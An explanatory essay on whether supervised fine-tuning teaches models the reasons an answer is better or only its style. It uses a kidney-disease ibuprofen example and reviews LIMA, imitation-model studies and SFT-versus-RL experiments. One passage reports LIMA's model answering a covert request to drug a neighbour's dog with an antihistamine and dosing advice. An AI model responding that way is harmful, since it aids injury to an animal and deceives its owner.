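# Whether imitation learning captures why an answer is better, and how to test it

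## What training on expert answers does, and what it would mean to learn the reasons

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that can already continue text and train it on questions paired with expert-written answers to make those answers more probable. This is a form of imitation learning because the expert's answer is the only target. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe SFT as the foundational way of aligning language models with what people want.

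It's less clear what the model learns from this training. An expert's answer has a recognizable style (measured, orderly, full of caveats), and it is also right for some reason. Training could teach the style, the reason, or a mixture, and nobody would notice the difference until someone asked a question where copying the style without understanding the reason led to a wrong answer. Medicine has many such questions, because advice that is right for most people can be wrong for the person asking.

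### The training step

SFT starts from a base model, a network that has only been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, used base models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, pretrained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and internet books. A base model can continue a medical leaflet, or a forum argument about whether the leaflet is right, but it has no settled habit of answering questions.

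The developers then add demonstrations. A demonstration is a question paired with an answer for the model to imitate, which an expert (or sometimes a stronger model) has written. For one demonstration, the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ tokens in the expert's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token after the question and all the expert's earlier tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. Training lowers the average of this sum over the whole set of demonstrations. Only the answer counts towards it in the version that Askell and colleagues used: they left the question's tokens out of the loss and found that this improved performance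 significantly.

Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease asks what to take for back pain, and the expert's answer begins "I'd avoid ibuprofen". After "I'd", the base model gives "take" a probability of 0.30 and "avoid" a probability of 0.05. A single training update on this answer raises the model's internal score for "avoid" and lowers the scores of all other tokens, each in proportion to its probability, so the score for "take" falls more than most. The weights change very little. On the next pass, "avoid" might have a probability of 0.06, which would reduce the loss at that token from 3.0 to 2.8. The same thing happens at every other position in the answer, including the commas.

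The weights are shared across all questions, so this nudge also changes what the model does elsewhere, and the loss doesn't determine where. "Avoid" could become more likely at the start of any medical answer, wherever ibuprofen comes up, or when someone with kidney trouble asks about a drug that strains the kidneys. Each of these changes would lower the loss on this demonstration by the same amount. A second demonstration, where an expert recommends ibuprofen to a patient with healthy kidneys, would start to distinguish them, but only if the model learns to use kidney health rather than some other difference between the two questions.

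### Two answers to one patient

The kidney patient who asks about back pain might get a careful answer or a misleading one. The careful answer reads: "I'd avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees to it. It can reduce how well the kidneys filter, and taking it for a long time can damage them. Paracetamol is safer for occasional use." The misleading answer reads: "I'm sorry, back pain is miserable. A short course of ibuprofen, taken with food and at the lowest dose that helps, is a sensible choice for most people."

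The misleading answer is good advice on its own. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, tells clinicians to consider oral NSAIDs (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen) for low back pain, at the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* similarly tells patients that most adults can use ibuprofen, ideally with or after food. But both include a caution that the misleading answer omits. NICE tells clinicians to weigh the risk to the heart and kidneys, and the NHS page lists a kidney condition among the reasons it may not be suitable.

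Guidance for kidney patients is firmer but does not ban NSAIDs. In its guideline on chronic kidney disease, NICE links short-term NSAID use to a reversible fall in kidney filtration rate and long-term use to a possible worsening of the disease, and it asks for caution and monitoring. The international KDIGO guideline (2024) warns that people with the disease may be more susceptible to medicines toxic to the kidneys, and it advises limiting over-the-counter products that may harm them. The plainest official wording is in a UK government safety notice, *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) reminder on renal failure and impairment*, which says patients at risk of renal impairment "should avoid NSAIDs if possible". The US National Kidney Foundation's *Watch out for Your Kidneys When You Use Medicines for Pain* gives the same advice to people with low kidney function unless a doctor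 tells them otherwise, and it describes acetaminophen (paracetamol) as safer for occasional use.

So one short course of ibuprofen wouldn't necessarily injure this patient. The misleading answer is worse because it gives the patient a general rule without mentioning that they are an exception to it. The patient may not notice the omission. In a survey by the charity Kidney Care UK, around three quarters of people with chronic kidney disease had not known before their diagnosis that long-term or high-dose NSAIDs could affect their kidneys.

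Under NICE's back-pain guideline, clinicians should not offer paracetamol alone for low back pain. The careful answer is therefore probably worse for a patient with healthy kidneys, since it warns them off a reasonable drug and recommends paracetamol instead. Its disadvantage is mild, because the NHS page does suggest trying paracetamol before ibuprofen for pain in general. The pair is useful because which answer is better depends on a fact about the patient that neither answer contains.

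### Form, facts and grounds

A model trained on demonstrations like the careful answer could learn form, facts or grounds from them. Form is whatever could stay the same if the advice were wrong, such as tone, length, layout and vocabulary. Both answers above have decent form, and the misleading one is arguably warmer. Facts are general statements that are true no matter who is asking, such as that ibuprofen can reduce how well the kidneys filter. Grounds are the facts and considerations that make one answer better than another for a particular question.

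A model can learn a fact without using it as a reason to prefer one answer over another, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, it might correctly answer a question about whether ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, but still favour the answer that recommends ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease.

Defining "using it where it counts" by behaviour lets an experimenter check it without looking inside the model. Under this definition, a model has learned the grounds if its preference between two answers changes when, and only when, a fact that matters changes. "Preference" here means only which answer gets the higher score, for example the log-probability that the model gives to the answer's text. The experimenter edits the patient's question and keeps both answers word for word the same.

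| Edit to the kidney patient's question | Should the preference change? |
|---|---|
| The patient is a retired bus driver and no longer a retired teacher | No |
| In place of the diagnosis, the patient reports an eGFR (estimated kidney filtration rate) of about 38 for the past year | No. NICE classes 30 to 44 as a moderate to severe reduction, so the fact is the same in other words |
| In place of the diagnosis, the patient reports that a recent test found normal kidneys | Yes, towards the ibuprofen answer |
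| The kidneys are normal, but the patient takes lisinopril for blood pressure and is dehydrated after two days of vomiting | No. The careful answer should still win, for a different reason |

The last row is based on NIDDK's *Keeping Kidneys Safe*, a patient page from the US National Institutes of Health. Healthy kidneys can usually protect themselves when blood pressure drops, but blood pressure medicines make this harder in a dehydrated patient, and NSAIDs can also interfere with it. A model that had only learned to associate the phrase "kidney disease" with "avoid ibuprofen" would get this row wrong, and probably the eGFR row too.

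The row about normal kidneys tests whether the model is only matching words. The careful answer mentions kidneys, so any question that mentions kidneys makes that answer more probable. A question reporting that the kidneys are normal contains the same word but reverses the fact, so if the model's preference doesn't change, it was based on the word, not the fact.

Keeping the answers fixed also helps separate a model's response to the patient's kidneys from its general preference for one answer's wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the careful answer a log-probability of −118 for the kidney patient and −135 for the patient with normal kidneys, and gives the ibuprofen answer −110 for both. The ibuprofen answer scores higher both times, perhaps because it's smoother or because similar sentences are common on the web, but its lead shrinks from 25 to 8 when the kidneys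 are diseased. A bonus for smooth prose would add about the same amount to both leads and roughly cancel in the comparison, so the shift of 17 suggests some response to the kidneys. The model still fails under the definition, since it would rank the wrong answer first for the patient who is at risk. An experiment should record both the ranking and the shift, to distinguish this model from one whose lead never changed.

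A long enough table of drug and disease combinations could meet this definition on every test its compiler had foreseen, so the tests also need cases that the demonstrations never covered. For example, KDIGO prefers low-dose colchicine or steroids to NSAIDs for gout attacks in people with kidney disease. If a model trained only on demonstrations about back pain also shifts its preference in the right direction for gout, memorised pairings become a much weaker explanation.

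### Ratings, and why a low loss is not enough

Human raters still have to judge which answer is better, so researchers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one question and a record of which one the raters preferred. This format suits advice that is hard to mark as right or wrong. Askell and colleagues make this point about a well-known set of article summaries that trained workers had ranked in pairs. They note that one of any two summaries is usually better, although no single summary is "correct".

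Researchers can train on such pairs directly. The result is a preference model (also called a reward model), which reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number $r$. Askell and colleagues trained theirs with the loss

$$L_{\text{PM}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, about 0.05 when the better answer leads by 3, and about 3.05 when the worse answer leads by 3. The worse answer therefore directly affects training, whereas the SFT loss doesn't include a worse answer.

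Researchers can also use pairs only for testing. Human ratings withheld from training for this purpose are called held-out ratings. Askell and colleagues split the summary data into 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing. A model's ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it scores the raters' choice higher, and guessing gets 50%. An SFT model can be tested in the same way if there is some way to read a ranking from it.

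A low SFT loss on held-out expert answers doesn't establish that a model has learned what experts know. If experts reliably warn kidney patients off ibuprofen and reliably recommend it to others, a model that predicted their answers perfectly would have to respond to kidney disease as they do. But real models predict imperfectly, and the loss doesn't show where their errors are. Suppose two models are scored on a 200-token expert answer that tells a kidney patient to avoid ibuprofen. The first matches the experts' style slightly better, so its loss is 0.05 lower on each of 199 tokens, or about 10 lower in all. The second does better only on the word "avoid", to which it gives a probability of 0.9 while the first gives 0.1, so its loss there is 2.2 lower. The first model's total loss is therefore nearly 8 lower, even though it gets the medicine wrong.

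The loss is also lenient about the decisive words. Each term takes the expert's own preceding tokens as given. When the expert has already written "because of your kidneys, I would", the step to "avoid" takes little medical insight, and the model gets credit for it anyway. In use, the model has to produce that opening itself. (Yu and colleagues list the mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias, among the known limitations of plain imitation, along with overfitting and limited generalisation.)

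A model could score perfectly on expert answers without learning to rank bad ones. The loss measures how closely the model's output matches expert text, and experts seldom write bad answers. If no expert would write either a clumsy but harmless answer or a dangerous one, a perfect imitator gives both a probability near zero, and the loss doesn't determine which is more probable. People who rate answers routinely make such comparisons. Testing whether a model has learned why an answer is better therefore requires pairs that include worse answers, with ratings the model has never trained on.

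Researchers disagree about what such evidence will show. On the form view, which its proponents call the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and demonstrations mainly teach it which format to use. On the substance view, demonstrations can also teach a model why an answer is better, if they are rich enough. Yu and colleagues claim this about answers that contain long written-out reasoning, though they give no experiment at that point. On the comparison view, good answers alone are not enough to determine the reasons, so a model must also train on worse answers beside the better ones, or on explanations of how they differ.

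## The view that demonstrations teach mostly form

Defenders of the form view point first to the amount of training data. A base model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, while a set of expert demonstrations may contain fewer than a million. They argue that if a model answers well after so little extra training, the demonstrations can't have taught it much beyond what an answer should look like. On this view, the model in the kidney patient example learned about ibuprofen and kidneys in pretraining or not at all, and picked up only the measured tone and the caveats from the experts.

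This view makes two claims, one about where a model's ability comes from and one about what fine-tuning changes. The evidence for the first is strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker than it looks, at least when applied to the grounds for an answer.

### How little training is enough

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 questions and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 750 came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote 200 answers themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used the plain SFT loss and no preference model.

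Much of the curation concerned style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only well-rated answers between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and dropped any that used the first person or referred to other answers. They gave their own answers a uniform tone, but the questions covered as wide a range as they could manage.

Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003 (all as of April 2023). DaVinci003 had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that a preference model scores highly. LIMA also tended to beat a model trained from the same base on 52 times as many demonstrations. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, human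 annotators agreed with each other 78% to 82% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. A rather small set of examples should therefore be enough to align a model.

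Their smaller experiments fit this view. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples barely changed the scores ChatGPT gave its answers. By contrast, adding 30 examples of a new kind made a large difference. A model trained on the original 1,000 examples, which included no conversations, failed on 15 of 42 turns in conversation. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. The model had probably learned how conversations work during pretraining, since 30 dialogues seem too few to teach it.

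They also found that as training went on, the model's loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse and worse, but ChatGPT rated the model's own answers higher and higher. They ended up choosing the final version by hand.

The online critique *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the hypothesis is vague and that the LIMA results include no benchmark tests. Later experiments also cast doubt on the corollary, finding that more data, or better-targeted data, improved reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 1,000 examples of a single task greatly outperformed LIMA's 1,000 on that task. It also isn't clear how much the careful curation mattered. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, picked the 1,000 longest answers from standard datasets and beat LIMA-style selection, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges.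 Long answers may contain more to learn from, or the judges may be biased toward length.

### Which words the training changes

A small training set is only indirect evidence about what the model learned. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base models token by token. The tuned model first wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then checked where it ranked the token the tuned model chose. They called the position "unshifted" if the base model ranked that token first, "marginal" if it ranked it second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked it lower.

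Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. The tuned model was Llama-2's chat version, which had RLHF as well as SFT, but two models with SFT alone gave similar results, with 5% to 7% of positions shifted in all three comparisons. The tokens that shifted most often included "However", "cannot", "Here", greetings, and the "Remember" that opens a closing reminder. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight were unshifted.

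This is good evidence that the tuned model draws on the base model's facts. It is weaker evidence about grounds, because the method gives every token the same weight. Suppose that, in the answer to the kidney patient, the base model's first choice after "I'd" was "take" and its third was "avoid". A tuned model that switched from "take" to "avoid" would have reversed the advice, but the analysis would class the change as marginal. The following sentences about why ibuprofen is bad for the kidneys could all be unshifted, since the base model predicts them with the tuned model's "avoid" already in its context. The label "stylistic" is also doubtful for some of these words. "However" adds little in many answers, but in "However, with your kidneys" it introduces the exception that makes the answer right.

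Lin and colleagues then left out the training. They put a general instruction and three example answers in the assistant style before each question, 1,011 tokens in total, and let the base model continue. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, factuality and other qualities. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while its SFT version averaged 4.44. Prompted Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its SFT counterpart, 4.33 against 4.46. The larger Llama-2-70B reached 4.62 with a single example. That example was about renewable energy, so it wasn't the source of what the model got right on other subjects.

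Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern inside the network. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they report that the base and tuned versions of a 32-billion-parameter model represent text almost identically through most of their layers, with a similarity score above 0.98, and diverge towards the end, where the score falls to about 0.94. They describe the idea that SFT mainly draws out pretrained abilities as a dominant perspective, but they hold that SFT also encodes new information, by the same process as pretraining though with far less data.

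### Convincing answers with missing facts

LIMA's ratings could not show whether crowd workers had noticed factual errors. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared such ratings with scores on factual benchmarks. A first version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, was released in 2023, when several groups were claiming that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it.

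"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reports training base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from a broad collection of about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which system wrote each answer.

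The workers rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. But adding more imitation data soon stopped raising the ratings, and on benchmarks of exam questions, factual recall, coding and school mathematics, the models trained on more of it did no better than the base model, or did worse. Using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

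The imitation models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the 13-billion-parameter base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list in 83% of cases, so the imitation had almost no room left to improve. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the imitation. In one example, the imitation explains a machine-learning method with the same overview, numbered list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but its content is completely inaccurate. Gudibande and colleagues think crowd workers without expertise or much time miss such errors. Lay people who rate medical advice could miss errors for the same reason.

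Taken alone, that result strongly supports the form view, but Gudibande and colleagues also trained models on narrow sets of ChatGPT answers, each for one task. For factual questions, they started from ten real question-and-answer pairs and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more like them. For summarization, they used ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages.

| Model and imitation data | Natural Questions (factual recall) | News summaries (word overlap with reference) |
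|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 17 | 22.1 |
| 7B, broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| 7B, narrow | 22 | 29.2 |
| 13B, none | 20 | 27.3 |
| 13B, broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| 13B, narrow | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 13-billion-parameter model's 11-point gap to ChatGPT on factual questions. So imitation can improve accuracy when the demonstrations focus on the task. But the factual benchmark counts exact matches, so training a model to write chatty paragraphs may lower its score, and training it to give short answers may raise it, without changing which facts it can recall. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. If they are right, some of the fall from 20 to 15 and some of the rise to 27 reflect form, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

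"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes fine-tuning as a light way of training a model to extract knowledge it already has. It warns against imitating a much stronger model, because training on answers that require knowledge the student lacks may teach it to guess. The 2023 version calls imitation "a false promise", while the milder 2024 version says imitation is useful for some purposes but falls short of its full promise.

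The warning limits where the result applies. These base models lacked much of what ChatGPT knew, so they could hardly have learned its reasons from its answers. Imitation has a better chance in the ibuprofen case, because public health pages plainly state the risk to kidneys and a large base model was probably trained on many of them. The model only has to use that fact when this patient asks.

### Sound format, damaged content

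Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, studied a base model that already had a good deal of mathematical ability. By "format" they mean a written step-by-step solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model specialized in mathematics, on only ten worked solutions, then repeated the training with those solutions damaged in various ways.

| The ten training examples | Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) |
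|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions with steps | 64.0 |
| Steps with a wrong final answer | 62.6 |
| Steps in disrupted order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Correct final answers without steps | 8.3 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the correct solutions raised accuracy from 54.2% to 81.2%. (Yang and colleagues give the relative gain, 49.8%; the absolute gain is 27 percentage points.) Solutions with wrong final answers raised accuracy almost as much. Five random draws of ten correct examples gave nearly the same results, so the effect doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples.

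They conclude that the gains come mainly from format. They also tested whether stronger teachers would get models past format. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, made worse training examples than those from a small model whose style resembled the student's. More data didn't bring deeper reasoning either. Going from 2 to 10 examples per subset raised the average from 62.4 to 65.3, but larger sets of up to 2,500 never got above 64.2. The benefit also varied by model. Over six benchmarks, the ten examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 34.5 to 57.3, while the weaker DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9 to 10.2 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math stayed at 59.2.

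The evidence is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Yang and colleagues list two scores for the untrained model on one benchmark of college mathematics, 21.6 and 37.5, so the size of the gain on that benchmark is uncertain. A solution with a wrong last line may still contain mostly sound steps. More thorough damage did reduce the 26-point gain, by almost half with garbled text and by about two thirds with mismatched solutions. Garbling and reordering also damage the format, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from format and how much from content.

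The most important row here is the one for bare answers. Training on ten correct answers without steps lowered accuracy to 8.3%, far below the untrained model. Presumably the model works the problem out by writing the steps, and can't do this once it has learned to answer immediately. So "format" in this experiment still counts as form, but it affects how often the solution is right as well as how it looks.

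Medical answers could have a format like that. Suppose the experts always review a patient's other conditions before they recommend a drug. A model that copied only this habit would write "you have chronic kidney disease" just before it discussed ibuprofen, and its pretrained knowledge that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys might then lead it to advise against the drug. The model would have learned only a format, but one that leads it to use the reasons for a better answer.

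Yang and colleagues contrast format imitation with "genuine" reasoning. But a model that solves 81% of MATH-500 after ten examples has some way of solving those problems that it did not learn from the examples. Their experiment indicates that this ability came from pretraining. Determining whether it counts as reasoning would require other tests, such as altered problems.

### A definition in bits

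By this point "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" were carrying much of the argument, and nobody had defined them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity becomes

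$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. With a good language model at hand, a short one may do. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many complex tasks of practical interest need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

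Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python scripts that adapt a model with a prompt, fine-tuning examples or a small set of extra weights. They measured the combined length of each script and its compressed prompt, examples or weights, excluding standard software libraries. This measure allows a direct comparison between LIMA's small dataset and the prompts of Lin and colleagues.

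The programs were often small. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model (32 billion parameters) to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. In following formal instructions, the models reached their best performance with programs of a little over a megabyte.

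The last few points can cost far more. A 3-billion-parameter model reached its best mathematics score only with a program of around 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each. After its developers had put it through their own full post-training, program length hardly mattered beyond 10,000 bits. (That post-training included the training data for the same benchmark, which may explain part of the effect.)

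The new definition gives defenders an answer to some critics. Several took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples would bring a model to its best possible performance, and showed that this is often false. Since the new definition includes the performance level $\delta$, a task can require only a short program to reach 72% and a long one to reach 85% without contradiction. Other critics counted an ability as superficial only if retraining a model's output layer could bring it out, and found that mathematics needs more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that retraining only the output layer gives neither short programs nor high accuracy, and see no reason to tie superficiality to it.

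Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a length below which adaptation counts as superficial, and they can't estimate how long the programs would be without a model. More importantly for imitation learning, the new definition drops the claim about format. A task can be anything with a scoring rule, including ranking two answers to a kidney patient as clinicians would. If 500 bytes were enough to make a base model do that well, the new hypothesis would be true of medical judgement, and the model would be responding to grounds.

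Program length could help show that the model had not just memorized a table of drugs and diseases. A program of 4,358 bits is too short to hold a large table. At one bit per pair, it could store at most 4,358 yes-or-no entries, with no room for the names. Success on a wider range of cases would have to come from pretraining.

### What a few examples can select

So the fact that a little data is enough doesn't show that the model learned only form. If a base model can already continue a text as a pharmacist who checks the patient's history would, a few demonstrations might make it do so by default. Those demonstrations would have selected a way of judging, which would take no more data than selecting a tone.

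In a simplified calculation, the base model is a mixture of possible writers, two of whom sound equally professional. The first adjusts the advice to the patient's kidneys, and the second gives everyone the general rule. Suppose the first is a hundred times less common in the mixture than the second. When an expert demonstration steers a kidney patient away from ibuprofen, the first writer gives the decisive word a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3, while both give every other word the same probability. Each such demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the first writer by 3. Ten of them multiply the odds by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, so odds of 1 to 100 become about 590 to 1.

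If every demonstration concerns a patient with healthy kidneys, the two writers may be equally likely to produce each answer. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds by 1, so a thousand of them leave the odds at 1 to 100. Gradient descent does not literally update a mixture in this way, but the calculation shows that the dispute should focus less on the number of demonstrations than on whether they include patients for whom a merely professional-sounding answer would have differed from the one demonstrated.

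LIMA offers a small piece of evidence here. Its training set included 13 prompts with some degree of malice or toxicity, to which Zhou and colleagues wrote full or partial refusals with reasons. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model responded safely to 80%, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. One user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, in a way that would "look natural". The model recommended an antihistamine, described the side effects and began a dosing guide. The answer is orderly and considerate, but it ignores the implied malice, which should have changed it. The form view predicts this kind of failure, but so does the calculation above, if the 13 refusals dealt mostly with open malice and so gave the model little training in recognising hidden malice.

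To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs demonstrations in which experts act on a fact that the base model has already learned. Suppose the model in the earlier invented example is the base model. Reporting diseased rather than normal kidneys moved its relative preference towards the careful answer by 17 units of log-probability. If demonstrations teach only form, fine-tuning should make expert-sounding answers more probable for both patients but leave that difference at about 17. If demonstrations can also select a way of judging, the difference should grow, as should similar differences for drugs and diseases that no demonstration mentioned.

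## The view that demonstrations can teach substance

Supporters of the substance view accept that models trained by imitation often learn only the form of a good answer, but they blame the demonstrations and the training schedule. The model may have seen too few examples, the examples may have left out the reasoning, or the developers may have stopped training too early. If so, better data or longer training should fix the failures without any change to the SFT loss.

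Several groups have tested this, nearly always on mathematics, code or puzzles, where a program can check the answers. Their results are good evidence that imitation can teach procedures, but weaker evidence about advice to patients.

### Errors that outlast the format

An early test, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separated errors of form from errors of reasoning. The researchers trained Llama-3 base models on school mathematics problems and on two-step questions, such as which government post the star of a particular film later held. The demonstrations broke each problem into smaller questions, answered those in turn, and then gave the final answer. They compared the base models with versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples, and the full sets of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,700 two-step questions. GPT-4o classified the errors in each wrong answer as layout,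 reasoning or, in mathematics, arithmetic errors, and one answer could have several kinds.

Layout errors dropped within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as the form view predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set. Accuracy $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. The researchers repeated the mathematics test on a newer set of problems, in case the models had seen the old ones in pretraining, and found a similar trend.

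They also report that, for the 8-billion-parameter model, the total number of mistakes in mathematics tracked reasoning errors more closely than layout errors, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). This adds little, because there were only four versions of the model to compare, and a wrong answer nearly always contains a wrong step, so total mistakes and reasoning errors were almost bound to rise and fall together. The levelling-off is better evidence because it shows that the later examples weren't teaching layout.

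The model may not have gained new knowledge either. A model that can already do each step but often fails to combine them correctly could become more reliable with training. That would fit the form view's claim that ability comes from pretraining, but not its claim that demonstrations mainly teach a format.

### Using a fact from the question

A second experiment in the same work comes closer to testing whether a model learns the reasons behind an answer. The researchers collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and wrote a direct and an indirect question about each. One event was that Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The direct question was which artist had that song, and the indirect one was the name of the artist's father. To answer the indirect question, a model has to combine the news with other knowledge.

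With the event in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter base model answered 34 of the 100 indirect questions correctly. A version trained on the two-step demonstrations, which contained no recent news, got 71 right, and a version trained on LIMA's 1,000 general assistant answers got 48. Learning to answer like an assistant may therefore explain about 14 points of the gain, and the other 23 probably came from demonstrations of how to connect facts. But some of the gain had another source, since the model trained on two-step demonstrations also beat the base model without the news, by 27 to 12.

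The kidney patient's question has a similar structure, because the model has to combine the patient's stated diagnosis with what it learned about ibuprofen. But in a question about the artist's father, the connection to follow is explicit. The patient asks only what to take for back pain, so the model has to infer that the kidneys matter.

### When the rules change

The best-known evidence against the substance view comes from comparing learning from demonstrations with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model has to combine four card values with arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, then as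 11, 12 and 13 at test time. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". In both tests, the prompt included the new rule.

They also changed the visual input between training and testing. The model trained on black suits and then played with red ones, or trained on routes in New York and then navigated other cities. All the runs started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, and continued with either RL or more SFT.

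| Change at test time | Starting model (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, places described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, places shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

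SFT made the model worse in every case. The rule changes matter most because the prompt contained the decisive fact and the trained model's answers no longer reflected it. A medical model with the same fault would keep recommending ibuprofen after the patient mentioned kidney disease.

RL's advantage is less impressive in the card game, where it gained only 3 to 3.5 points under the new values. RL also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues tried RL on the card game without SFT first, every run failed because the base model rambled and the scoring program could find no answer to reward. RL also couldn't fix a model that had had too much SFT.

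### Instructions that never varied

A drop from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model was still giving compass directions, and later work found this kind of failure in a similar setting. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the test instructions renamed these moves as digits, letters or arbitrary symbols, both models' success rates fell to zero.

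They then gave the models the new instructions but scored their answers by the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama 90%, so the models could still solve Sokoban but were ignoring the new instructions. Early in training, most of their answers had used the new names correctly, but the models lost that ability as training went on.

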